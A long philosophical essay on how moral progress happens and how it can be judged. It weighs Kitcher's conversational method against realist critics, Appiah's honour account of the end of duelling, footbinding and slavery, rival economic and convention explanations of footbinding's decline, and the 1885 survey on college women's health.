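Kitcher draws his method from the abolition of slavery, the expansion of women's opportunities and the acceptance of same-sex love. Slavery gave rise to what he calls a problem of exclusion, in which people complain of their treatment but the powerful do not listen. He distinguishes this from cases where the people affected have come to accept their treatment and do not complain.

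His remedy is a conversation that leaves nobody out. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress*, a review of the 2021 book, lists the eleven principles of the method. A situation calls for attention if some person or group resents the fact that the accepted morality permits it. If the complaint is urgent, it should lead to an inquiry, and the inquiry should take the form of an ideal conversation, which has three requirements:

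- Someone represents the perspective of every person with a stake in the matter.
- The participants consider only proposals and supporting judgments that are consistent with the best available information.
- The participants are mutually engaged, meaning that each takes the others' wishes seriously and adjusts their own in response.

Kitcher's third requirement, the most unusual, is that participants first set aside desires that conflict with what they already agree on, and then each give some priority to what the others want. If two people's wants still clash, the participants consider what many other people would think of those wants, and then what people would think of those reactions. If they still disagree, they explain and discuss how they are weighing all this.

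Kitcher uses this conversation to define justification, progress and truth. A response to a moral problem is justified if the participants in an ideal conversation, representing everyone affected by the old or the new situation, would endorse the change. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further justified changes. The statement "slavery is wrong" is true if people introduced the corresponding rule, "do not hold slaves", through a progressive change and would keep it through all further progressive changes. Kitcher likes the pragmatist philosopher William James's remark that truth "happens to an idea". His best candidates for moral truths are rough generalisations, such as "it is right to tell the truth". On other questions, different traditions might go on making progress forever without agreeing, and then none of their answers would be true.

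Britain's debate over slavery was far from an ideal conversation. The enslaved had almost no part in it, and Kitcher calls the conversation that Woolman started flawed and distorted. He therefore has to vindicate abolition by what a better conversation would have concluded. That conclusion depends heavily on who sets the conditions for the conversation. For example, Kitcher says a conversation is defective if it relies on mistaken ideas about the world, including the belief in a divine being who tells people what to do. That condition would have excluded Woolman's own arguments, along with those of nearly everyone he was trying to persuade. An eighteenth-century planter, told that the ideal conversation was against him, could fairly have replied that the abolitionists would not have recognised it as ideal either.

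### What makes the conversation authoritative

One objection is that conversation did not bring about the great reforms. A commentator in *Moral Progress*, whom Kellogg quotes, calls much of the history of moral progress "a history of power", in which the oppressed eventually seized some power. Kellogg finds this too simple as well, because it does not explain how settled preferences change. He thinks long conflicts can change habits where discussion fails, citing assisted dying in the United States. The debate was stuck on whether such deaths were suicide or homicide until Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, deliberately challenged the law. A court convicted him of homicide in 1999, and more than twenty years later several jurisdictions permitted assisted death under special conditions. Rehren (2024) goes further and doubts that anyone has yet shown that moral reasoning causes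 moral progress, directly or indirectly.

Kitcher can answer this, because he never claimed that past reformers followed his method. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he describes the great changes as unnecessarily slow and unsteady, and says a better method could have taken them faster and further. Similarly, a court can reach the right verdict after a bad trial, and we can use the rules of a good trial to say what went wrong. But if unheard people usually have to disrupt things before anyone listens, as Anderson's argument about contention suggests, then Kitcher's method leaves out the most difficult step, because it begins by inviting them to talk.

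A deeper objection is that it is unclear why the outcome of the conversation should count as right. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) applies a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial tries to establish whether the accused committed the crime, which is already settled, so even a properly run trial can reach the wrong verdict. A fair lottery has no correct winner apart from the person who wins the draw. Kitcher writes that progress "happens when justification sticks", which makes his conversation look more like the lottery, since there is no independent fact for it to get wrong.

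The rules of the conversation then need some other support. According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Kitcher finds them by studying the changes that people are most confident were progress. He says that the ideal conversation comes into view if we "compress the history, collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". But to do this we must already know who the heroes were. If we derive the rules from abolition because we are sure that abolition was progress, we can't use them to prove that it was. The rules might still help us judge a new claim, but only if we have some other ground for our confidence that abolition was progress.

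The same article suggests that the rules could instead be justified because the procedure serves a fundamental human need, which for Kitcher would be the need to make up for limited altruism. This is more promising, but it changes the theory. If a change is good because it meets that need, then we can ask whether any given outcome met it, and the conversation becomes a way of finding out, much like the trial.

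Kitcher defends his proposals by arguing that they support one another. People in an ideal conversation would probably endorse equal chances of a worthwhile life, and the ideal of equal chances explains why everyone should take part in the conversation. Someone who wanted to develop the talents of a privileged few and ignore everyone else would need a method for continuing ethics on those terms, including a way to decide who counted as privileged. Kitcher thinks such a method is very hard to find. That may be true only of methods a philosopher today would accept, since many societies ran for centuries on rules that assigned privilege by birth, and their members taught, revised and argued about those rules. Fuerstein finds that the theory of John Dewey, the philosopher Kitcher follows most closely, depends openly on liberal principles, and the ideal conversation seems to depend on them too.

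### Doubts about the long run

Kitcher defines truth by what people would keep through endless further progress, so he needs some reason to expect that anything will last. Braddock and Rosenberg contrast ethics with science on this point. Scientists can hope to converge on one set of theories because the laws of nature stay the same. But the conditions that make a moral rule useful change, so a useful rule can become harmful, just as a polar bear's white coat hides it on ice but exposes it once the ice has melted.

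They describe two possible futures. In one, a cheap source of energy ends all scarcity, so failing to share hardly matters. Rules about sharing would then serve no purpose, though most people would still think them correct. In the other, resources become so scarce that two people cannot both survive on what they have, and following a rule of equal shares would kill them both. If circumstances keep changing on this scale, moral rules might cycle and never settle, and on Kitcher's definition few or none of them would be true.

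Braddock and Rosenberg quote a partial answer from *The Ethical Project*, where Kitcher says that some human needs are permanent and that people will need a rule of honesty as long as they communicate. He answers only "Perhaps" to the question of whether we can show that any present rule would survive all further progress. He also thinks that people can act well without judging the whole course of history. They can know that a change solved a problem they had without knowing whether their descendants will keep it.

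That is reasonable advice for a reformer, but it weakens any vindication of a past moral change. On Kitcher's account, the abolition of slavery would count as an improvement for the people who lived with slavery and its aftermath, but its status as a moral truth would depend on future events. A realist can make the stronger and simpler claim that holding slaves in 1750 was wrong whatever anyone does in the year 3000.

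### Whether Kitcher needs moral truth after all

In *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, Rottschaefer (2012) accepts most of Kitcher's history but argues that it makes sense only if there are moral facts. Kitcher complains that realists leave a gap between feeling uneasy about slavery and knowing that it is wrong. Rottschaefer points out that Kitcher has a similar gap, since he must explain why such feelings tend to lead to progress rather than arbitrary change. Kitcher's explanation is that empathy lets reformers pick up desires that others have ignored. To show that these desires are not arbitrary, he adds that they come from objective features of social life and are "felt by virtually all members of our species".

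Rottschaefer considers this already a modest form of moral realism. People need food, shelter and protection from violence whatever their moral code, and believing that a code meets those needs does not make it so. There are therefore facts about what is good for human beings, and empathy is a fallible way of detecting them. On this reading, Woolman's unease was a response to a sign that something was wrong. He still needed to talk it over with others because such a sign can mislead.

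Braddock and Rosenberg make a similar point on behalf of realism, though they do not endorse it. Kitcher thinks Woolman was justified in working for change to the extent that empathy moved him. If moral truths depend on everyone's interests, impartial empathy would also tend to lead people to those truths, and a realist would not have to suppose that Woolman had any mysterious insight. Kitcher might reply that Woolman should have distrusted his conclusion because nearly everyone disagreed with him. But Woolman had listened to his opponents, and the critics think his opponents' arguments often rested on factual mistakes, bias and failures of empathy. Disagreement of that kind gives a person less reason to doubt their own conclusion.

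Woolman's case weakens this reply. He wrote little in his journal about suffering and a great deal about religious duty, and Kitcher thinks Woolman may have been driven by anxiety about his own salvation. To the extent that he was, Kitcher does not regard the process as reliable, and a realist should not either. Still, Kitcher and the realist agree that reformers had to notice that the slaves' interests were frustrated, but they disagree over whether to call this a moral fact.

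### Whether the injustice of slavery helped to end it

A realist can look for moral facts in the history of institutions as well as in the minds of reformers. In "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997), the political philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of slavery helped end it. Enslaved people had interests in material well-being, running their own lives and being treated with dignity, and slavery violated all of them. It was unjust because nobody who was free, informed and reasonable would have agreed to be a slave. For the same reason, slaves ran away, resisted and worked unwillingly, and their owners had to spend heavily on force. This made slavery harder to sustain than arrangements that served people's interests better. Cohen adds that many people opposed slavery because they believed it was unjust, and that its injustice helps explain that belief.

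Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, defends a general version of this idea, the Naturalist-Realist Hypothesis, which holds that objective moral facts plausibly caused some progressive social changes, such as the rise of democracy, the abolition of slavery and the growth of gender equality. The mechanism depends on treating moral facts as part of the natural world. If the wrongness of slavery consists in what it does to people, that wrongness can change a society through their suffering and resistance, much as a drought can bring down a government by ruining harvests. Realists who place moral facts outside the natural world cannot use this mechanism. They have to say that people grasp such facts by reason, which brings back the question of why Woolman grasped them and his neighbours did not.

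The standard reply is that the slaves' suffering and interests explain these events without any further moral fact. If a historian has already described the floggings, the escapes, the Jamaican revolt of 1831 and the beliefs of the people who signed the petitions, it is hard to see what she would add to the explanation by writing that slavery was unjust. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the general point with the example of someone who sees young men burning a cat and judges that this is wrong. Harman argued that the observer's upbringing explains the judgment and that the wrongness itself explains nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon held that the wrongness does explain the judgment.

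Rottschaefer tries to break this deadlock with research on how parents teach children right from wrong. Some parents rely on force and threats, some show anger and withdraw affection, and some point out how the child's behaviour affects other people. Studies since the late 1950s have found that pointing out these effects works best for getting children to adopt a rule as their own. Rottschaefer imagines a girl, Sonia, who hits her baby brother. If she learns best by attending to his distress, then his distress helps explain what she comes to believe, along with her mother's authority.

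The research supports a role for harm in moral learning, but Harman could accept that. He denies that the wrongness of the harm explains anything further. Sonia's case also differs from Woolman's because her mother already knows the rule and passes it on, whereas Woolman came to reject something most people around him accepted.

A realist like Luco has a better answer, which is that injustice doesn't have to explain anything beyond what the causal history already explains. If injustice simply is a certain kind of damage to people's interests, then a historian who describes the damage has already described the injustice. The two explanations no longer compete, but a defender of slavery could accept every event in the history and still deny that such damage is injustice. To answer him, the realist needs a separate argument that starts from something the defender already accepts. Such an argument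 was available in the American debate, because slaveholders had themselves defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were content.

Cohen's causal claim also has only partial support in the British record. The revolt in Jamaica fits it well, but slavery was not failing as a way of producing sugar. More importantly, slavery had violated the interests of slaves for thousands of years, so that violation cannot by itself explain why Parliament acted in 1833, or why, as Brown argued, a lasting movement against slavery arose only once. Injustice may have made slavery easier to overthrow once other conditions were in place, and Cohen's argument doesn't require more than that.

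### Truths that become accessible late

Realists also need to explain why so many intelligent people missed the truth for so long. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher and a realist, answers in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023) that some moral truths become accessible only at a certain point in history. Mathematics is a rough parallel, since nobody could have proved a theorem of calculus before others had developed the algebra it depends on. If morality is similar, people in the past could have reasoned well and still been unable to reach some conclusions that seem obvious today.

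This fits some moral claims better than others. Before there were elections, nobody could have seen that voters are owed a secret ballot. The wrongness of slavery is a harder case, because the idea was available to Gregory of Nyssa long before the public was willing to act on it.

Nagel's idea could also excuse almost any new claim, including a mistaken one, because the claim's supporters can always say that earlier generations were not yet in a position to see it. This explanation is convincing only if they can identify something specific that people lacked before and have now, such as an experience, a concept or an argument, and show how the claim depends on it.

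### What would vindicate a new claim

Kitcher holds that a new moral claim would be vindicated by a completed ideal conversation. Nobody can hold such a conversation, since it would have to include all human beings, even those not yet born. Real groups can approximate it, and in the discussion that Justice Everywhere reports, he called French president Emmanuel Macron's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. He would like similar groups all over the world to form and talk to one another. Where participants cannot agree, Kitcher would let willing groups try living by the claim and see how it goes. He also insists that there are no moral experts. A philosopher or an AI system could therefore propose a claim for discussion but could not vindicate it alone, however good its reasoning.

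A realist would ask what best explains why people came to accept the claim. The claim gains support if they accept it because of the features that would make it true, and loses support if self-interest, fear or fashion explains their belief equally well. There is little such evidence for a new claim, because few people hold it and it has not yet changed any institution. But one can already check whether its first supporters had their facts right, paid attention to everyone it affects, and answered the best objections. Kitcher would want to know the same things about a conversation.

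The two views disagree about whether a conversation that goes well can still reach a mistaken result. Suppose that well-informed and sympathetic people endorsed some practice, and that their successors went on endorsing it through every later improvement. A realist could still say that all of them were wrong, but on Kitcher's definitions the practice would be morally right, so they could not be wrong about it.

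## Duelling, footbinding and Appiah's account of honour

Kitcher and his realist critics ask how reformers such as Woolman came to a new moral belief, while the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asks why whole societies began to act on such beliefs when they did. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he studies the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and slavery in the British Empire. He argues that people had long known the moral arguments against all three practices but carried on. They stopped within a few decades, once they came to see the practice as dishonourable. Appiah took the idea of a moral revolution partly from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. In the Big Think interview *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, he says that a moral revolution usually takes a generation.

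### Honour as a right to respect

Appiah defines honour as a right to respect under a social code. People can have this right because of who they are, as an English gentleman did, or because of something they have done, such as a heroic act. Those who break the code lose the right and, if they care about their honour, feel ashamed. An honour world is a group of people who acknowledge the same code, and they are the people whose respect matters to a person of honour. Such a person wants to deserve respect as well as receive it, so honour is more than reputation. People also share in the honour of the groups they belong to, so citizens can feel ashamed of what their country does.

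Appiah distinguishes two kinds of respect. People give recognition respect to someone for having a certain status, which a person either has or lacks. They give esteem to someone for doing well by some standard, so esteem comes in degrees and people compete for it. A reviewer in the Times Literary Supplement (2011) gives the example of the Duke of Wellington, who had the same recognition as other gentlemen, and esteem as a great general. The distinction helps Appiah answer the complaint that honour belongs to aristocratic societies, because everyone can have recognition equally. The reviewer doubts that the two kinds are separate, since people who recognise a police officer's power also judge whether it is legitimate. But even if recognition involves a judgment, that judgment could be the same for everyone.

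### The British duel

In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman had to accept a challenge to a duel from another gentleman or lose his honour. If a man of lower rank challenged him, he was supposed to refuse and beat the man with a horsewhip. Common law and Christian teaching condemned duelling, and critics had argued against it for centuries with almost no effect.

In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused Wellington, then prime minister, of dishonesty and refused to apologise. According to a review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, Wellington fired first in the pistol duel that followed and missed, perhaps deliberately, and Winchilsea fired into the air. Wellington fought to defend his honour as a gentleman, even though he would have faced trial before the House of Lords and lost his office if he had killed Winchilsea.

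Appiah explains the end of duelling mostly in terms of class. Duelling had set gentlemen apart, but in the early nineteenth century merchants, lawyers and doctors took it up too. The old aristocracy looked down on these men, and duelling could no longer mark superior rank once they practised it. A popular press and wider literacy also exposed duellists to public ridicule. Appiah thinks this ridicule did more than morality to end duelling, although one English gentleman killed another in a duel as late as 1852.

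The reviewer accepts that changes in class mattered but sees no reason to dismiss the moral arguments. Once aristocrats no longer lived in a separate honour world, the old objections may have carried more weight with them. He also complains that Appiah doesn't explain the origin of the new idea of honour, under which a duel was beneath a duke's dignity. In a Marxist review, *Analysing honour*, Harvey (2011) goes further and argues that moral revolutions happened because social revolutions were happening at the same time. On this view, duelling ended because a rising capitalist class was replacing the aristocracy that had kept it going.

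If Appiah is right, some gentlemen gave up duelling out of snobbery, because lawyers had begun to fight duels too. The lawyers' duels were no reason to think duelling wrong, though they may have made aristocrats more willing to admit that it was.

### National honour and the dignity of labour

In Appiah's account, honour contributed to British abolition in three ways. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, which made the slave trade a matter of national honour. Later, the industrial towns of the Midlands and the north competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petitions. Appiah gives most weight to the self-respect of working people. Manual labour had long brought little respect. As British workers came to claim respect for their work, they saw slavery as an insult to everyone who laboured.

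The historian in The New York Review of Books thinks Appiah's account fills part of a gap, because historians had rejected the economic explanation of abolition without agreeing on another account of why Parliament acted. But he objects that Appiah treats the moral arguments against slavery as unchanging and always available. Augustine, Aquinas and most other major thinkers had accepted slavery, and large numbers of people met antislavery arguments only in the late eighteenth century. By then, Quakers and Methodists had helped to spread a new sensitivity to cruelty, and existing charities and campaigns for wider voting rights had shown how to organise. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, appealed to national honour but also argued that the nation needed humility. The historian adds that nobody can now get direct evidence of what motivated the main actors.

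Appiah makes a stronger case for the delay than for its cause. Most Britons thought slavery immoral for a generation before they acted against it, so something other than moral belief was missing. It could have been a sense of dishonour, but also an organised campaign or the political influence that Dissenters later gained. In *Making Change* (2024), Appiah himself puts more weight on organisation, arguing that a movement succeeds by creating an identity, such as "abolitionist", that people from many social classes can share.

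### Footbinding and the opinion of foreigners

Footbinding began in China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and was normal by the Ming (1368–1644). An adult, usually the mother, bent a young girl's four smaller toes under her foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped for years. According to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996), the Manchu rulers issued edicts against the practice in 1665 and 1847, but both failed. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, also without apparent effect.

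Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874. Kang Youwei, a Chinese scholar and reformer, began a campaign in 1883. China's defeat by Japan in 1895 convinced many educated officials that the country had to modernise, and in 1898 Kang asked the emperor to ban footbinding. He argued that Western nations were strong because mothers there did not bind their feet and so had strong children. He also argued that footbinding exposed China to more ridicule than anything else. A coup ended that year's reforms and Kang fled to Japan. But the court issued an edict against footbinding in 1902, and the new republican government banned it in 1912.

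For Appiah, the decisive change was that educated Chinese came to see footbinding as a national disgrace. High-status families stopped, and lower-status families copied them, as they had earlier copied the binding. In *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, the political theorist Sharon Krause (2011) objects that this is a story about reputation. She points out that honour, on Appiah's own account, also requires people to live up to a code for their own self-respect, and that he says almost nothing about such a code in the Chinese case. Kang mentioned the girls' suffering but dwelt on what foreigners thought.

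Kang's points about weak children and competition between nations were apparently new, which also counts against the claim that no new arguments were involved. But a new argument can persuade people without being a good one. Western nations differed from China in many ways besides their treatment of women's feet, so Kang's comparison was poor evidence that footbinding had made China weak.

Haidt (2010), in *In the Eyes of Others*, largely accepts Appiah's history but doubts that honour can still work this way in large, mobile and diverse societies. His example is the University of Virginia, where he taught. Its honour system dates from 1842, when its few hundred students came from planter families who watched one another's reputations. The university later grew to 21,000 students from all over the world, and students who learned of cheating usually did nothing. If Haidt is right, Appiah's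 explanation may fit a small class of Chinese officials better than it fits people considering a new moral claim today.

### Footbinding as a convention

Mackie's explanation of the end of footbinding centres on marriage expectations rather than honour. Parents bound their daughters' feet to secure them a proper marriage, because they expected other parents to require bound feet in a bride. A family might have preferred that nobody bind feet, but if it stopped alone, its daughter might never marry. Mackie compares this to driving on one side of the road. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party once decreed that the pious must drive on the right, but withdrew the decree within two weeks after several serious accidents.

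Mackie's model concerns n + 1 similar families whose children marry one another. Let L(x) be the value to one family of binding when x of the others have stopped, and let R(x) be the value of not binding. If nobody else has stopped, binding is better, so R(0) is less than L(0). If everyone else has stopped, not binding is better, so R(n) is greater than L(n). Both values rise as more families stop, and two numbers determine what happens:

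- *k* is the number at which R(k) = L(0). A group larger than this is better off with natural feet than it was when everyone practised binding.
- *t* is the number at which R(t) = L(t). Once more families than this have stopped, each remaining family does better by stopping too, and the practice collapses.

Since L also rises, *k* is smaller than *t*. A group whose size is between *k* and *t* benefits from stopping together, but a single member could do better by going back to binding, so the group needs a way to hold members to the agreement. The missionaries' society of 1874 used a public pledge, in which members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge gave unbound girls future husbands, and Mackie notes that breaking it would have damaged a family's honour. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000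 members.

Campaigners also told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. In the model, such information lowers L and raises R, so fewer families are needed to reach either threshold. If *t* falls below the number who have already taken the pledge, everyone else follows. This would explain why the practice lasted so long and then ended so quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, because bound feet did not recover.

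Mackie applies the same model to female genital cutting, where direct evidence shows that people can oppose a practice and still take part in it. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted to abolish the practice. But 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. In a later work, Mackie reports that villagers in Senegal had devised a pledge like the Chinese one without knowing of his article, and that nearby villages then made similar pledges.

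### Girls' work and factory yarn

Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue that village families bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at spinning, weaving and other handwork. Once cheap factory yarn and cloth reached local markets, this work lost its value and mothers stopped binding. Lin Jiao, who reviewed the book, reports that Bossen and Gates gathered information from about 5,000 elderly women and interviewed 1,943, most of whom had bound feet. Their fieldwork ran from 1991 to 2010 in sixteen counties across eight provinces. At every site, footbinding declined as the local textile industry grew or factory textiles arrived. One site was Ding county, the modern name for Tinghsien, so the rapid decline there that Mackie cites may have had an economic cause.

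One woman, whom Bossen and Gates call Lovely Flower, was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, made her walk home and sat her down to spin. She later spun for other people for money or steamed bread. But her mother said she did it because no family would want a bride with big feet. Jiao objects that the study did not include marriage as a variable, so it could not show whether work or marriage mattered more. She also points out that some girls had their feet bound well before or after they began handwork.

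Handwork is statistically linked to footbinding, but not especially strongly. *How moral progress happens* (Hadshar, 2022) quotes Bossen and Gates's finding that the odds of having bound feet were 2.144 times greater for girls who did handwork for income. This figure is not adjusted for other differences between the girls. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyses related surveys and controls for family wealth, birth year, education and other factors. Its estimates imply odds about 1.6 times greater, though a further check left the result uncertain outside Sichuan province. It also reports that girls with bound feet spun neither more nor less cotton per day than other girls. Hadshar sees this as a problem for the theory because she would expect binding to have increased output if that was its purpose.

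The same surveys count against the idea that laws ended footbinding in the villages. About two-thirds of the women who answered the question had heard of a ban when they were girls, but hearing of one made no difference to whether their feet were ever bound. Before the book appeared, Gates had told Mackie that the women she interviewed almost never recalled hearing the campaigners' message. He replied that the campaign could have reached villages indirectly, through the example of higher-status families.

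Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips cite earlier research showing that, for most of the early twentieth century, bound feet did not help most women marry or marry into a richer family. This counts against Mackie's account less than it seems to, because the convention he describes depends on what parents expected. A mother who believed that unbound feet would ruin her daughter's chances of marriage could not test the belief without risking her daughter's future, a situation Mackie calls a belief trap.

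These accounts mostly concern different people. The surveys covered mainly inland villages and included very few elite women, while the campaigners worked mostly in cities. Footbinding declined in the cities in the 1900s and 1910s, but it remained a majority practice in the countryside until the 1920s or 1930s. After about a week of reading secondary works, Hadshar tentatively concluded that the campaign hastened the end of footbinding in cities by years or possibly decades, and that economic change would have ended it anyway. This is a reasonable compromise, though the evidence for the cities is thin. New ideas and factory goods reached the villages along the same roads and rivers, which makes their effects hard to separate.

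### Why a claim wins and whether it is right

If Bossen and Gates are right, one girl might have escaped footbinding because a railway had brought factory yarn to her county, while a girl of the same age in a more remote county had her feet bound. Binding was no less wrong in the remote county. The year each county gave up the practice depended on transport and prices, so it is almost no evidence of whether the campaigners were right.

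The cause of a claim's uptake is whatever led people to accept the claim or act on it. The claim's justification is the reasons for thinking it correct. The two largely coincide when people accept a claim because they have examined good evidence. Otherwise, people can accept a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth, or ignore a well-supported one, as they did Gregory's.

The cause of a change still affects how strongly people's acceptance of a moral claim counts as evidence for it. If families stopped binding their daughters' feet only because yarn became cheap, the change has little resistance to rival explanation, the last of the seven marks. The moral claim may still be right, because there may be other reasons to accept it.

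There are several reasons to condemn footbinding. About 24 per cent of the women with bound feet in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's surveys said their feet had become infected, and the surveys could not include girls who had died. People believed that binding promoted health and fertility, which was false, and that it improved a girl's marriage prospects, which was untrue for most women by the early twentieth century. Confucian teaching also condemned mutilation of the body, so campaigners against footbinding could appeal to a principle that many of their opponents professed. Women's testimony is less clear-cut, because women defended the practice and mothers usually did the binding. But a woman who believed her daughter's future depended on footbinding was not free to reject it.

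The rival explanations also differ in how much moral reasons could have contributed to the end of footbinding. On Mackie's account, parents who joined a pledge society may already have concluded that footbinding was wrong, and needed only enough other families to join them to make it safe to stop. The need to coordinate can explain the delay, but moral reasons could still explain why these parents wanted to stop. On Bossen and Gates's account, mothers did not have to change any moral belief, because the work that made binding useful had disappeared.

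Appiah's cases differ in whether honour led people to a good reason for change. An aristocrat who gave up duelling because tradesmen had taken it up was not responding to anything wrong with duelling. Foreign ridicule of footbinding was also a poor guide, since foreigners might equally have laughed at a harmless custom. Still, it may have made some people reconsider what they were doing to their daughters. The British workers are a better case for Appiah. If they opposed slavery because they saw that slaves deserved as much respect as they did, their sense of honour had led them to a good reason for abolition.

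Appiah's theory does little, though to settle whether a moral change was justified. He says that honour can lead people to do wrong, as when men kill female relatives to protect the family's honour, and that we have to make sure what it supports is good. His history helps explain how a society comes to act on a moral argument, but he needs other grounds to judge whether the argument was sound.

Low acceptance of a moral claim is equally hard to interpret. An observer who looked only at what Somali parents did would have concluded that they approved of genital cutting, although most of the students in the survey wanted it abolished. Before treating resistance to a new moral claim as evidence against it, one would need to know whether people reject the claim or accept it but have too much to lose by acting on it alone.

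## Women's equality and the testing of claims about women

British abolitionists won without defeating the belief in a natural hierarchy of races. Campaigners for women's equality had to answer their opponents' factual claims more directly, because much of the case against equality concerned what women's minds and bodies could bear. Some of these claims were specific enough to test, but no one could test them until women were allowed to try the things they supposedly could not do.

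### The untried alternative

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), the English writer Mary Wollstonecraft agreed that many women of her day were vain and poorly informed, but she blamed their upbringing, which taught them to please men and gave them little chance to learn anything else. She compared them with army officers, who also had a superficial education and were also fond of dress and dancing. Since the officers were men, their faults could not come from being female. Wollstonecraft wanted women to have room to develop before anyone judged how their intellects compared with men's.

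Her moral argument did not depend on the result of that comparison. She held that human beings have rights because they have reason, and asked why men alone should judge what is good for women if women have reason too.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill replied to people who thought experience had shown that women should be subordinate to men. A central part of his case was that no society had tried anything else, and experience of one arrangement cannot show that it is better than another. He added that no society had chosen this arrangement after weighing the alternatives. Mill accepted that the case for equality also rested on theory so far.

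This removes one of the opponents' arguments but does not show that equality would work. A cautious conservative could answer that an arrangement found in every society probably serves some purpose, and that a failed trial might do great harm. Mill thought that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify the restriction. He also distrusted the feeling that women's subordination was natural, because "unnatural generally means only uncustomary". He wrote that in the Middle Ages the rule of the nobility seemed natural to the nobles and almost as natural to the people under them.

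Equality was easier to try out in a college than in a whole society, and by the 1870s several American colleges had admitted women.

### Clarke's warning and the survey of 1885

Edward Clarke, a Boston physician who had taught at Harvard's medical school, thought these colleges were endangering their women students. In *Sex in Education* (1873), he argued that girls needed much of their energy to develop their reproductive organs, and that sustained study diverted it. He expected this to cause nervous illness, disorders of the womb and infertility. Clarke did not deny that girls could master the same subjects as boys, and he thought an education suited to their bodies might produce better results than anyone had yet seen. But he believed that teaching schoolgirls by boys' methods was already harming them, and would do more damage as colleges adopted co-education.

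Clarke supported this with case histories of young women who had fallen ill. Such cases cannot show how often study makes women ill, because women who study and stay well have no reason to see a doctor about it.

The Association of Collegiate Alumnae, which women graduates had founded in 1882, decided to collect better evidence. A committee chaired by Annie Howes sent forty questions to the 1,290 women who had graduated from twelve colleges and universities by 1882. It received 705 replies (54.65 per cent), nearly half of them from Vassar, a women's college. The Massachusetts Bureau of Statistics of Labor tabulated the answers. Howes reported in *Health Statistics of Women College Graduates* (1885) that 78.16 per cent of these women had been in good health when they entered college and that 77.87 per cent were in good health at the time of the survey, when their average age was about 28.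 During college, 138 became less healthy, 149 became healthier and 418 did not change.

Howes answered "conclusively, no" to the question of whether higher education harmed women's health, and called college training a physical benefit. Her evidence for a benefit was that the share of women in less than fair health fell from 20 per cent on entering college to 17 per cent later. But the share in good health had not risen, so the improvement appears only if women in "fair" health count as healthy. The Bureau concluded more cautiously that a college education "does not in itself necessarily entail a loss of health".

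The survey had no proper control group. Howes compared the graduates with 246 women whom the physician Mary Putnam Jacobi had questioned, of whom about 56 per cent were in good health. But Jacobi's women came from every class, while the graduates probably came from families that could afford better food and medical care. Howes also used figures for 1,032 working girls in Boston, of whom 92.2 per cent were in good health when they started work and 76.2 per cent when the Bureau questioned them. This suggests that paid work may have been harder on health than study, but it doesn't show how the graduates would have fared if they had stayed at home.

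The philosopher John Dewey (1885) reviewed the survey for the journal *Science* in *Education and the Health of Women*. He did not dispute its general conclusion but thought it was too early for "optimistic congratulations". He noted that 19.5 per cent of the graduates had become less healthy at college, compared with 16 per cent of the working girls. This comparison seems mistaken, because the figure of 16 matches the net fall among the working girls, from 92.2 to 76.2, while the figure for graduates does not subtract those whose health improved. The net fall among graduates was only 0.29 percentage points.

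Dewey's better point was about age. The table shows how the graduates' health changed during college and is based on the counts in the 1885 report. Five women did not give their age.

| Age at entering college | Number | Less healthy (%) | No change (%) | Healthier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or under | 128 | 28.1 | 54.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 to 19 | 410 | 17.3 | 62.9 | 19.8 |
| 20 or over | 162 | 17.9 | 53.7 | 28.4 |

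Clarke would have expected the youngest students to do worst, because he thought study did most harm while the body was still developing. Dewey also found that women who entered college within two years of their first period were more likely to have poor health there than women who entered later. These differences have other possible explanations. Very young students may have been under more pressure to keep up, and worry was more strongly associated with poor health than study was. Among women who worried about neither their studies nor personal affairs, 92 per cent were in good health, compared with 68 per cent of those who worried about both. Among women whose study was moderate, 85 per cent were in good health, compared with 79 per cent of those whose study was severe. Dewey complained that words like "moderate" and "severe" were too vague, and that the committee should have asked how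 many hours the women studied.

The committee also questioned only women who had graduated, so it may have missed the students Clarke worried about most, those whose health collapsed before they could finish. In 1874 James Orton, a Vassar professor, told a meeting of educators that 42 women had just graduated from a class twice that size. According to Vassar's published chronology, he also reported that men dropped out in large numbers, with Amherst graduating 62 out of 95 and Cornell 65 out of 261. In the previous year 11 per cent of Vassar's undergraduates had missed more than ten days through illness, and the share at Amherst was higher. Orton was defending his own college, but he at least compared women students with men.

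The graduates had to remember how healthy they had been about ten years earlier, and many must have wanted their colleges to look good. Howes replied that the share in good health was about the same among the first 455 women to respond as among all 705. This suggests that women who responded late were no sicker than those who responded early, but it is weak evidence about the 585 who never responded.

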